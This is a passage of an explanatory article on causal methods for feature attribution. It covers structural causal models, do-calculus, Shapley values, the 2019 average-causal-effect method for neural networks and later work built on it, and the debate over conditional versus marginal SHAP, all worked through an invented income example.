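# Causal methods for feature attribution, and what they assume about how features relate

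## What it means for an input feature to cause an output

Feature attribution methods score each input of a machine learning model by how much it contributed to the model's output. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant earns well above the average, an attribution divides that prediction among the applicant's education, job and other features. Engineers want these scores when a model fails unexpectedly, and a person whom a model has turned down may have a legal or moral claim to know why. Some methods take the gradient of the output, and others fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. Causal methods work out how the output changes when a feature is set to a chosen value (an intervention), or what the output would have been in a particular case had the feature been different (a counterfactual).

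The argument for intervening rests on treating attribution as a causal question. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) takes attribution to mean the effect of an input feature on the output. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) adds that someone who asks whether a feature caused a decision wants to know how changing the feature would change the decision, and that methods based only on correlations cannot estimate this.

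### Why correlation cannot answer the question

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. It has three facts about a person: the social status of the family they were born into (S), their education (E) and the seniority of their job role (R). Each has mean zero and variance 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Two equations describe how education and job role come about, and a third is the model, which predicts income:

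E = 0.5S + noise

R = 0.4S + 0.6E + noise

f = E + 2R

The noise terms stand for all other influences, such as luck or talent. They are normally distributed with mean zero, independent of S and of each other, and have variances of 0.75 for education and 0.24 for job role, which keep the variances of E and R at 1. Status is a column in the data but not an input to the model. E alone means education, while E followed by square brackets means an expectation, or average.

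Now suppose we set S to 1, overriding whatever normally determines it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(S = 1). Education then averages 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, job role averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the prediction averages 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.9. Without the intervention the prediction averages zero, so do(S = 1) raises it by 1.9 on average. This is an average causal effect, the expected output under an intervention minus the expected output under a baseline.

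People who happen to have S = 1 also have an average prediction of 1.9, but the observed average and the result of an intervention need not agree. Suppose instead that education causes S, with S = 0.5E + noise and the job-role equation unchanged. (S is now the status a person reaches in adult life.) The joint distribution of the three features is the same as before, with correlations of 0.5 between S and E, 0.7 between S and R, and 0.8 between E and R. Yet do(S = 1) now leaves education at its average of zero, job role rises only to 0.4, and the expected prediction rises by 0.8. The same data set fits both causal directions, so no calculation on the data alone can decide between 1.9 and 0.8.

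*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) draws a general distinction between associational and causal concepts. Associational concepts, such as correlation and regression, can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables alone, while causal concepts, which Pearl says include influence, confounding, explanation and attribution, cannot. Every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption that observational data cannot test. As the sample grows, a statistician's prior belief about a parameter matters less and less, but an assumption about the direction of a causal arrow matters as much as it did before.

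### Structural causal models and their graphs

The standard way to write down such assumptions is a structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. The equations above form such a model. They run in one direction only, so 0.5S produces E and not the reverse. The causal graph is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Here the arrows are S → E, S → R, E → R, E → f and R → f. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards, and its ancestors are the variables from which it is reachable.

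Three positions in a graph matter for what follows:

- A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Status is a confounder of education and job role.
- A mediator lies on a directed route from a cause to its effect. Education mediates part of the influence of status on job role.
- A collider is a common effect of two variables. Job role is a collider of education and luck.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate confounding with a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. The cheap treatment will show better results even if both work equally well, because the patient's earlier health influences both the prescription and the outcome.

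A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them even if they are independent. In the invented example, education and luck are independent, but among people in the same senior role, the less educated must on average have had more luck.

These facts together give a test called d-separation. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows linking them, whichever way the arrows point, and conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases where it has the same value. Conditioning on any variable along a path that is not a collider blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless one conditions on it or one of its descendants. A set of variables Z d-separates A from B if conditioning on Z leaves every path between them blocked. The Markov assumption links the graph to the data. As *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) states it, if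 Z d-separates A from B in the graph, then A and B are independent in the data after conditioning on Z.

Conditioning on both education (E) and job role (R) blocks three paths from status (S) to the prediction (f): S → E → f, S → R → f and S → E → R → f. R is a collider on the fourth path, S → R ← E → f, so conditioning on R alone would open it, but conditioning on E as well blocks it. Education and role together therefore d-separate status from the prediction. Among people with the same education and role, status carries no information about the prediction.

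### Seeing a value and setting it

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013, an online copy of a 1994 paper) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening by comparing a person who reads a value off a barometer with one who forces the needle to that value. Ordinary conditional probability treats the two cases alike, although only the first gives information about the weather.

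E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if somebody set X to x in every case. The intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. The joint distribution in the example is P(s) P(e | s) P(r | s, e), and do(E = 1) removes the factor P(e | s). Conditioning on E = 1 keeps that factor, so the result also reflects any information about status that can be inferred from education.

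The two averages differ for education. Among people with E = 1, average status is 0.5, because well-educated people tend to come from better-off families. Their average job role is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, and their average prediction is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. Under do(E = 1), average status stays at zero, so job role averages 0.6 and the prediction averages 2.2. The difference of 0.4 comes from the higher average status of people with E = 1.

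Nobody has to run the experiment to get 2.2. It is enough to record the confounder and adjust for it. A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as E ← S → R → f. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the back-door criterion: a set of variables Z will do if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The adjustment formula is then

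P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This formula takes the distribution of Y for each value of Z among cases with X = x, then averages these distributions using how often each value of Z occurs in the whole population. Weighting by P(z | x) instead would give the observational distribution. In the example, people with E = 1 and status s have an average prediction of 2.2 + 0.8s. The interventional average is 2.2, because mean status in the whole population is 0, while the observational average is 2.6, because mean status among people with E = 1 is 0.5.

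The clause about descendants is easy to overlook. An analyst who adjusted for job role as well as status would get 1 instead of 2.2, because adjusting for job role removes the effect education has through it, which is more than half of the total.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Adjustment is a special case of do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do to try to reach one that contains only ordinary probabilities. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, G is the causal graph, and (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) means that X and W together d-separate Y from Z.

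**Rule 1** lets one add or drop an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G without the arrows into X. If somebody has set both education and job role, for instance, learning a person's status adds nothing to what one knows about the prediction.

**Rule 2** lets one exchange an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. Removing the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths, so the condition amounts to saying that W and X block them all. Status has no causes in the model, hence no back-door paths, and this is why seeing S = 1 and setting S = 1 both gave 1.9.

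**Rule 3** lets one add or drop an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) means those members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W, judged after the arrows into X have gone. The rule covers interventions that make no difference to Y: sending somebody to university does not change the family they came from, so P(s | do(e)) = P(s). The awkward exception for ancestors of W has a reason. If W contains an effect of Z, then conditioning on W opens a collider at Z, between the intervention and Z's usual causes, and deleting the arrows into Z would hide that path.

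The adjustment for status takes three lines. The first is ordinary probability, the second uses rule 3 and the third uses rule 2:

P(f | do(e)) = Σ_s P(f | do(e), s) P(s | do(e))

= Σ_s P(f | do(e), s) P(s)

= Σ_s P(f | e, s) P(s)

An effect is identifiable if such a derivation exists, because one can then compute the effect from the graph and observed data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same observed distribution also agree on the effect. If nobody had recorded status, the effect of education would not be identifiable. The correlation of 0.8 between education and job role could come from a causal effect of 0.6 plus a hidden common cause, a causal effect of 0.8 with no hidden common cause, or a hidden common cause alone. The answer for do(E = 1) would be 2.2, 2.6 or 1, respectively.

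Huang and Valtorta and, separately, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes every do, the effect is not identifiable. According to a lemma in *Front-door Reducibility* (2025), each rule's graphical condition is necessary for its equation to hold in every model compatible with the graph. All of this takes the graph as given. An analyst who starts with the arrow between status and education reversed can apply the rules correctly and still arrive at 0.8.

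### From effects to shares: the Shapley value

Causal effects do not automatically make a good attribution, because they need not sum to the model's prediction. For a person with S = E = R = 1, the model predicts 1 + 2 = 3. The effects of setting each feature to 1 are 1.9 for status, 2.2 for education and 2.0 for job role, which sum to 6.1. The influence of status on job role, for example, counts under both status and job role.

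The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group, is the usual remedy. Start from the average prediction, with no feature known, and add the person's features one at a time until all are in. Each feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when it joins. That change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, write it as

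φᵢ = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where N is the set of all n features, T runs over the sets of features that can be present before i joins, and v(T) is the expected prediction when the features in T have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T precede i. With three features there are six orders. Status comes first in two of them, last in two, right after education alone in one and right after job role alone in one, and the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

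In any single order, the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the Shapley values do too. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal scores.

The formula does not specify v, and much of the dispute over causal attribution is about how to define it. Defining v requires choosing how to draw values for the features outside T while those in T keep their actual values. The conditional expectation draws them from cases in which the features in T had those values. The marginal expectation draws them from their usual joint distribution, ignoring T. A third option draws them from the distribution that follows an intervention on T. When T contains only status, the marginal expectation is 0 because the model does not use S, while the conditional expectation and the intervention in the invented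 world both give 1.9.

### Three versions of the independent-features assumption

Many attribution methods avoid this choice by assuming that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. This assumption can mean three different things, some easier to refute than others.

**The features are statistically independent.** This is the strongest version of the assumption, and Heskes and colleagues criticise most explanation methods for making it, including counterfactual methods that draw on causal ideas. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) traces how it entered SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. SHAP's designers, Lundberg and Lee, wanted the conditional expectation but found it hard to compute, so they assumed independence and used the marginal expectation instead. The two are equal if the features are independent.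 Anyone with the data can check this, and in the invented example the correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 rule it out.

**The features may be correlated through shared causes, but none causes another.** Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this assumption for neural networks. Their example is an image, where neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other because the same scene produced them, but painting over one patch does not change the pixels beside it. They note that the assumption fails for a recurrent network whose output at one step becomes its input at the next.

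For features of this sort, Janzing and colleagues apply back-door adjustment with the remaining features as the adjustment set, which gives the marginal expectation. The intervention breaks the link between the chosen feature and the rest but preserves the correlations among the rest. Observational data cannot refute this version as they can refute statistical independence. Unrecorded common causes, such as home region or a parent's occupation, could produce the same three correlations as the arrows in the example. In that case, do(S = 1) would not change anyone's education or job and would not affect the prediction.

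**The model's inputs can be set separately, however the real-world features are related.** Janzing and colleagues base their argument on this version. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a person's education, from the model input, which is the number given to the program. Education may well influence job role in the world, but an engineer can enter a high number for education and leave the number for job role unchanged. This requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs, which is true of any program. It is hardly an assumption about people, and data about people cannot refute it. Adopting it makes the question one about the program.

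The table gives the rise in the expected prediction when one feature takes the value 1, with the original arrows in place.

| Feature | Observed to be 1 | Set to 1 in the world | Only the model input set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status (S) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Education (E) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Job role (R) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Interventions in the world would also produce the last column if the features had only shared causes. A method that outputs 0, 1 and 2 may therefore depend on an assumption about how status, education and jobs are related, or it may not, and the numbers are the same either way. For status, the gap is the whole effect, because status influences the prediction only through other features.

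## Estimating effects when no feature is allowed to cause another

In 2019 Chattopadhyay and colleagues published what they believed was the first causal method for attribution in neural networks. It relies on the second version of the independent-features assumption, which says that no input causes another, though hidden common causes may make the inputs correlated. Much of the later work on causal effects in neural networks either reuses their definitions or tries to drop this assumption.

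### The network as a set of equations

Each neuron after the input layer of a feedforward network computes one number from the outputs of the previous layer, so the network is already a list of equations whose dependencies run from input to output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues turn this list into a structural causal model by adding an equation for each input neuron, which sets the neuron's value as a function of noise from outside the network.

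A question about education doesn't concern the hidden neurons, so we can remove them by substitution. We write the output as a function of the last hidden layer, replace each neuron in that layer with its own equation, and repeat this for earlier layers until only inputs remain. This is called marginalising out the hidden layers. It leaves a single equation, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ), and a graph with an arrow from every input to the output. The income model, f = E + 2R, already has this form.

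*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) still treats a network as a deterministic structural causal model whose inputs are exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them.

### A baseline made of many interventions

The score for setting input xᵢ to the value α is its average causal effect:

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline(xᵢ)

The first term is the interventional expectation, and the second is a baseline. When a patient either gets a treatment or does not, the obvious baseline is no treatment, but a continuous feature has no such natural zero. The problem with a fixed reference, such as an input of all zeros, is that adding the same constant to every input can change the attributions, as Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2017. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead average the interventional expectation over all values of xᵢ between its lowest and its highest, treating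 each value as equally likely. They choose this uniform distribution because it requires the fewest assumptions about who is intervening and why. An analyst who knows more can use another distribution or a single meaningful reference value.

A feature therefore gets a curve, with one score for each α. If the expected output does not change with α, the curve is flat at zero.

Suppose that status, education and job role each range from −3 to 3. Setting education to α gives an expected prediction of α, because job role still averages zero. The baseline is the average of α over the range, which is zero, so E = 1 scores 1. By the same reasoning, R = 1 scores 2, and status scores 0 at every value.

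The scores depend on the endpoints of the range, so one extreme value can change them. If a single person in the data has an education of 5, the range becomes −3 to 5 and the baseline for education rises to 1. The score for E = 1 is then 0, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

### Why the other inputs stay as they were

None of this settles what happens to job role when somebody sets education. Proposition 2 of the 2019 paper is that an input neuron under intervention is d-separated from all the other input neurons. Corollary 2.1 follows from it:

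P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ = α)) = P(xⱼ) for every other input xⱼ

Every path between two inputs runs through either a hidden common cause or an output neuron. Intervening on xᵢ deletes the arrows into it, which cuts the paths through common causes. An output neuron is a collider, so it blocks any path through it, and no open path remains between xᵢ and the other inputs.

The argument is valid, but it starts from the key assumption that no input causes another, since the model's equations for the inputs have only noise on the right-hand side. An arrow such as E → R would survive an intervention on education, but the proof doesn't need to deal with it because the model excludes it. Proposition 2 therefore restates the assumption in graph terms and is no evidence for it. The paper openly describes this assumption as the setting for its work.

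Features can be correlated as long as neither causes the other. If only hidden common causes linked education and job role, the method would use their correlation of 0.8 in full. The assumption that no feature causes another is easy to accept for neighbouring pixels, the paper's own example. A weaker defence in the paper is that machine learning models often make this assumption, with principal component analysis used to remove correlations where necessary. But that analysis replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them, and a mixture of education and job role does not show whether education leads to better jobs.

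### The Taylor formula

The direct way to get an interventional expectation is to take every case in the training data, overwrite xᵢ with α, run the network and average the outputs. If no feature causes another, this average is correct. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that its variance is high when there are many features, and that it takes a full pass through the data for every value of α. The first objection is weaker, because the error of a plain average depends on how much the outputs vary and how many cases there are, and only indirectly on the number of features.

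Their alternative approximates the network near the average input. Let μ be the vector of observed means with α in place of the i-th. The second-order Taylor expansion around μ is

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ ∇²f(μ) (x − μ)

where ∇f is the vector of first derivatives and ∇²f, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over x removes the middle term, since x − μ averages zero:

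E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) C)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the inputs under the intervention. The trace, Tr, is the sum over all pairs of inputs of the second derivative with respect to the pair times the pair's covariance. By Corollary 2.1, C is the covariance matrix of the training data with zeros in the row and column of xᵢ, because xᵢ is fixed at α and no longer varies.

For f = E + 2R, the second derivatives are all zero, and do(E = 1) gives f(1, 0) = 1. The covariance matrix affects the estimate once features interact. Suppose the model were instead S × E × R, with status as an input. Under do(S = 1), the means of S, E and R are 1, 0 and 0, and the prediction at that point is 0. But the second derivative with respect to education and job role is 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.8. An analyst who assumed the features were statistically independent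 would get 0.

Computing a full Hessian takes roughly one backward pass through the network per input, which is slow for images. The authors avoid it by splitting C into its eigenvectors, scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue to get a vector v, and taking a tiny step ε in both directions along v:

[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

The sum of these quantities over all the eigenvectors is the trace. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a network of four hidden layers, one computation took 0.04 seconds this way and 3.04 seconds with the exact Hessian. The two sets of second-order terms agreed almost perfectly. That agreement supports the shortcut but doesn't test the Taylor formula, because both calculations ignore terms beyond second order. The step size ε was set to 10⁻⁶, so the formula divides by 10⁻¹², and a reimplementation in single precision, which most networks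 use, would lose the signal in rounding error.

The last stage computes the interventional expectation at evenly spaced values of α and fits a polynomial to the results by Bayesian regression, using Bayesian model selection to choose the degree. The regression is ordinary, but the polynomial is called a causal regressor because the points it is fitted to come from interventions. Integrating it over the range gives the baseline, and evaluating it gives the score for any new value of the feature without running the network again. High predictive variance at some α suggests that more points are needed there.

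### When outputs return as inputs

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward. Chattopadhyay and colleagues unfold it in time and treat it as a feedforward network, provided its outputs never become inputs. In some recurrent networks, such as those that predict trajectories, each output becomes the next input. Intervening on one input then changes the inputs that follow, so Corollary 2.1 fails.

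In that case, the method computes the means and covariances from simulated sequences instead of the training data. It sets the chosen input to α in every training sequence, keeps the earlier steps as recorded, and lets the network generate what comes next. The Taylor formula then works as before. The method can therefore follow one input's influence on another if the network itself contains the equation connecting them. A recurrent network does, but the income model has no equation leading from education to job role, so one would have to model how education affects job role in the world.

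Simulating every earlier step would take a lot of computation, so the method also sets a cut-off. This is the longest lag at which the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the earlier input has a non-zero determinant, averaged over the data. The condition selects inputs that have a one-to-one relation with the output, so an input with a looser influence can fall beyond the cut-off.

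### What the experiments tested

The first experiment, a reasonable sanity check on an easy problem, trained a three-layer network on the Iris data set. The data set has four measurements of flowers from three species, which were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The causal regressors gave small petals a positive effect on the prediction of *Iris setosa*, medium ones on *versicolor* and large ones on *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species by petal width, and in the region it assigned to each species, petal width had a strong positive effect on the network's prediction of that species. For sepal width, the order was reversed in both the data and the network.

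The second experiment used generated sequences of 10 to 15 numbers, so it was known in advance which numbers indicated the class. The first three were all near 1 (class 1) or all near −1 (class 0), and the rest were noise around zero. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. For a test sequence, the causal scores were positive for the first two numbers but zero for the third, even though all three indicate the class. Integrated gradients, the comparison method, gave the third number a positive score. A further test checked which method was right by replacing each of the three numbers with noise around zero and counting how many of a million predictions changed.

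| Number in the sequence | Causal score | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

They concluded that the network never considered the third number. The counts are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. If a network took a majority vote of the three numbers, replacing any one of them would hardly ever change the result, because the other two nearly always agree, yet it would be wrong to say that the network ignores all three. Replacing one number at a time therefore cannot distinguish an unused input from a redundant one. In the first two rows, the causal score is higher for the second number than for the first, although noise in the first changed over two hundred times as many predictions. This is not a contradiction, because a count of changed classes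 and an average change in output are different quantities, but integrated gradients ranks these two numbers in the order that the counts suggest.

The third experiment used a recurrent network trained on flight recordings published by NASA, with its outputs fed back as inputs. The cut-off was about 20 seconds. The experiment compared a normal landing with one where the runway was slippery and the pilot could not brake in time. In the slippery landing, the method found that lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown was strongly affected by lateral and longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll up to 7 seconds earlier, which agrees with the report from the flight data recorder. It found no particular pattern in the normal landing. Integrated gradients produced maps that looked much alike for the two flights. The evidence is limited to a visual comparison of these two flights.

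A fourth experiment comes closest to meeting the assumption by design. The authors trained a generative model of handwritten digits whose inputs were ten switches for the class of the digit and ten independent normally distributed variables for its style. Setting the switch for a digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit lies. One style variable appeared to control rotation and another scale, while the rest had no visible effect. Inspecting the generated images led to the same conclusion. The authors knew the distribution of the inputs and could average over it directly, so the experiment supports the definition of the effect but does not test the Taylor formula.

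### Integrated gradients and the product example

Integrated gradients dates from 2017 and is still in use. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), for instance, uses it to estimate how probable different causal links are. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the actual input. Each feature's score is its average gradient times its change from the baseline. The scores sum to the change in output, which average causal effects generally do not.

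Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against integrated gradients with the function *y* = *ab* and a baseline of (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), the method scores *a* at about 3.5 and *b* at about 7.5. For (3, 100), the scores are about 51 and 245. They call the change in *a*'s score misleading because *a* has the same value and baseline in both cases.

An attribution for a that changes with b is less misleading than the paper suggests. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so a's contribution does differ between the two inputs. The average causal effect of a = 3 is the same for both because it averages over b. It therefore describes the model over the whole population, which is a legitimate aim. But the paper also uses these averages as maps to explain single predictions, where the dependence on b is part of the explanation.

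Averaging can hide a feature's effect completely. Suppose the income model is E × R, where education (E) and job role (R) both have mean zero. Setting education to any value α gives an average prediction of α times the mean of job role, which is zero. The same holds for setting job role, so both features score zero at every value even though the model depends on both. The gradient, by contrast, is non-zero for a person with E = R = 1. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the average prediction is the same at every value. Detecting the effect requires intervening on both features together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) makes the same point about the internal components of language models: because components need not combine linearly, a complete causal account of n components requires interventions on every subset,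 which takes 2ⁿ runs.

### A smooth formula on a network with corners

The Taylor expansion requires second derivatives, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues accordingly assume smooth activation functions. Yet their Iris network uses ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at the corners. With a linear output layer the trace term vanishes, and the formula reduces to f(μ), the output for an average flower with one measurement altered. All the information about correlations drops out. (An output layer that turns scores into class probabilities would put some curvature back; the paper does not specify the one it used.)

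In the model ReLU(E + R), with job role normally distributed as before, the true average output is about 0.01 when education is set to −2 and about 0.20 when it is set to −0.5, because people with above-average roles get past the threshold. The formula gives 0 in both cases. Taking tiny steps along the eigenvectors does not help, since they almost never cross a corner. A plain average over the training data avoids this problem. The definition of the average causal effect allows it, and it is the safer choice for a ReLU network of moderate size.

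The Iris results probably still hold. Thresholds on single measurements can almost separate the species, and for such data the output at the average flower is informative enough.

### What a score of zero for status means

The original model, f = E + 2R, avoids these difficulties because it is linear and the formula is exact. Status still scores 0, even though its effect is 1.9 if the arrows in the example are real. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, using the same four quantities of status, education, job role and income. They argue that the 2019 method can find only direct effects because it assumes the inputs are d-separated. To fix this, they add connections among the inputs.

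### Methods that built on the average causal effect

Several groups kept the definition and used it for training as well as explanation. One of them was working on domain generalisation, the problem of training an image classifier on some kinds of picture so that it works on a kind it has never met. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, start from the idea that the way features determine a label should be the same in photographs and cartoons. An encoder turns each image into a list of latent features, and a classifier turns these into a label. For every image they compute the average causal effect of each latent feature on the label, which gives a vector c. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

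max{ d(c, c₊) − d(c, c₋) + δ, 0 }

Here c₊ is the vector for a random image from the same class, c₋ is the vector for one from another class, d is the sum of absolute differences, and δ is a small margin. The penalty pushes images of one class towards the same pattern of effects. Their description also assumes that each latent feature is uniformly distributed when nobody intervenes on it, whereas the original 2019 method used the uniform distribution only for the intervention.

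The gains over ordinary training were small. Average accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on four photographic data sets (VLCS), and from 87.2% to 87.3% on a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS). Wang and colleagues ran each experiment twice, and on PACS the spread between runs exceeds the gain. The improvement is also hard to attribute to causality because their classifier is linear, and for a linear function the average causal effect is just a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the middle of its range.

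A more substantial use came from Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*. Experts often know roughly what an effect should look like: that more rooms make a house dearer, or that race should have no direct effect on a prediction of reoffending. Their method, CREDO, trains the network to comply. It compares slopes instead of effects, which removes the need for a baseline, and it relies on a simple result: if the other inputs keep their distribution, the slope of a feature's average direct effect equals the average partial derivative of the network. The penalty for N training cases is

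(1/N) Σⱼ max{ 0, ‖∇f(xʲ) ⊙ M − Gʲ‖₁ − ε }

where G holds the slopes that the expert wants, M is a mask that selects the features for which there is an expert opinion, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tolerance. If the expert supplies only a shape, such as a straight line or a U, a search over its parameters picks the version with the best validation accuracy.

On synthetic data about grape yields, where the true equations are known, the error in the direct effect of acidity fell from 0.600 to 0.064, while accuracy went from 82.95% to 82.60%. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the learned effect of being African American moved closer to zero (its error fell from 0.055 to 0.016), and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Kancheti and colleagues say the method does not compromise accuracy, which is a little overstated, since accuracy on Boston house prices fell from 88.2% to 85.3%. With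 heavy noise in the test data, a network trained with the method to predict fuel consumption kept 79.74% accuracy, compared with 68.35% for ordinary training, though it did slightly worse than ordinary training with light noise. The method relies on the expert's knowledge being correct, and accuracy dropped from 86.27% to as low as 83.40% when Kancheti and colleagues deliberately imposed a wrong slope for race on a medical data set.

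Like the original method, the direct-effect version of CREDO misses effects that pass through other features. If an expert required status to have no effect on predicted income, f = E + 2R would already comply, however much status affects education and jobs. CREDO also has a version for total effects, which drops the assumption that no feature causes another. It needs to know which features lie between the chosen one and the output, and it fits a separate regression for each of them. The causal graphs of the eight real data sets were unknown, so the experiments on them could cover only direct effects.

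Kancheti and colleagues also list Khademi and Honavar (2020) and Yadu and colleagues (2021) as following the 2019 definition. More recent work tends to keep treating a network as a causal model and to give the inputs a structure of their own. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) does this, as its title indicates. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) marginalise out the hidden layers as the 2019 paper did. However, they make the opposite assumption about the inputs, that features can cause one another but cannot have hidden common causes.

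Their score measures how much of the variation in the output originates with a feature, excluding variation it passes on from other features. They compare it to a relay race, in which a runner who receives the baton late should be held responsible only for the delay he adds. In the income example, substituting the equations into one another gives a prediction of 1.9 times status, plus 2.2 times the noise in education, plus 2 times the noise in job role. The variances of these three parts are 3.61, 3.63 and 0.96, so status and education each account for 44% of the variation and job role accounts for 12%. Job role had the highest score when no feature could cause another, but it now has the lowest because most of its variation comes from status and education.

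## Whether real-world relations between features should count

If we know a person's education but not their job role, the conditional expectation fills in the job role from people with the same education, and the marginal expectation fills it in from everybody. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which to use when computing Shapley values.

### A package defined one way and computed another

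The argument goes back to SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all represent a prediction as a base value plus one score per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only such scores with three properties: the scores and base value add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not specify how to predict with a feature missing. For that step, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation but computed the marginal one.

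The choice matters even for a linear model. Marginal scores are then each feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, so an applicant with S = E = R = 1 gets 0 for status, 1 for education and 2 for job role. Conditional scores depend on the expected prediction given the features we know. As before, this is 1.9 if we know only status, 2.6 if we know only education and 2.8 if we know only job role. It is 2.76 if we know status and job role, and 3 for any other pair. Averaging each feature's contribution over the six orders gives 0.69 for status, 1.16 for education and 1.14 for job role. Both sets of scores sum to 3, but the conditional scores give nearly a quarter of that total to status, which the model does not use.

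### The marginal expectation as an error

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) say that using the marginal expectation is a mistake that can make explanations completely wrong. They start from Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values by a weighted regression over sets of features. They keep the regression and change only how the method draws values for the missing features.

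In one version, Aas and colleagues assume that all features are jointly normal, so a standard formula gives the conditional distribution. In another, they weight each training case by how close it is to the applicant on the known features and average the model's outputs with those weights. The weighting works well when few features are known, but hardly any case is close to the applicant on many features at once. They therefore also tried using the weighting for up to three known features and the joint-normal formula for more.

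In a simulation with ten skewed and dependent features, Kernel SHAP's scores were off by 1.182 on average and the combined method's by 0.199. Tree SHAP, a version for tree-based models that was meant to allow for some of the dependence, was off by 1.181. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, every new method was more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

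The difference can reverse the apparent effect of a group of features. Aas and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of people's bank accounts, and sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the new method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

In their simulations, Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from "true" Shapley values, which they computed from the conditional expectation. One of the ten simulated features had no influence on the outcome, but its "true" score was generally not zero because it was correlated with the others. A method that gave it exactly zero would then have counted as wrong. The simulations show that the new methods estimate the conditional expectation well, but not that it is the right thing to estimate. The same limitation applies to *A Comparative Study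 of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), which sorts the later estimators into six classes and calls the results of assuming independence biased.

### The copied feature

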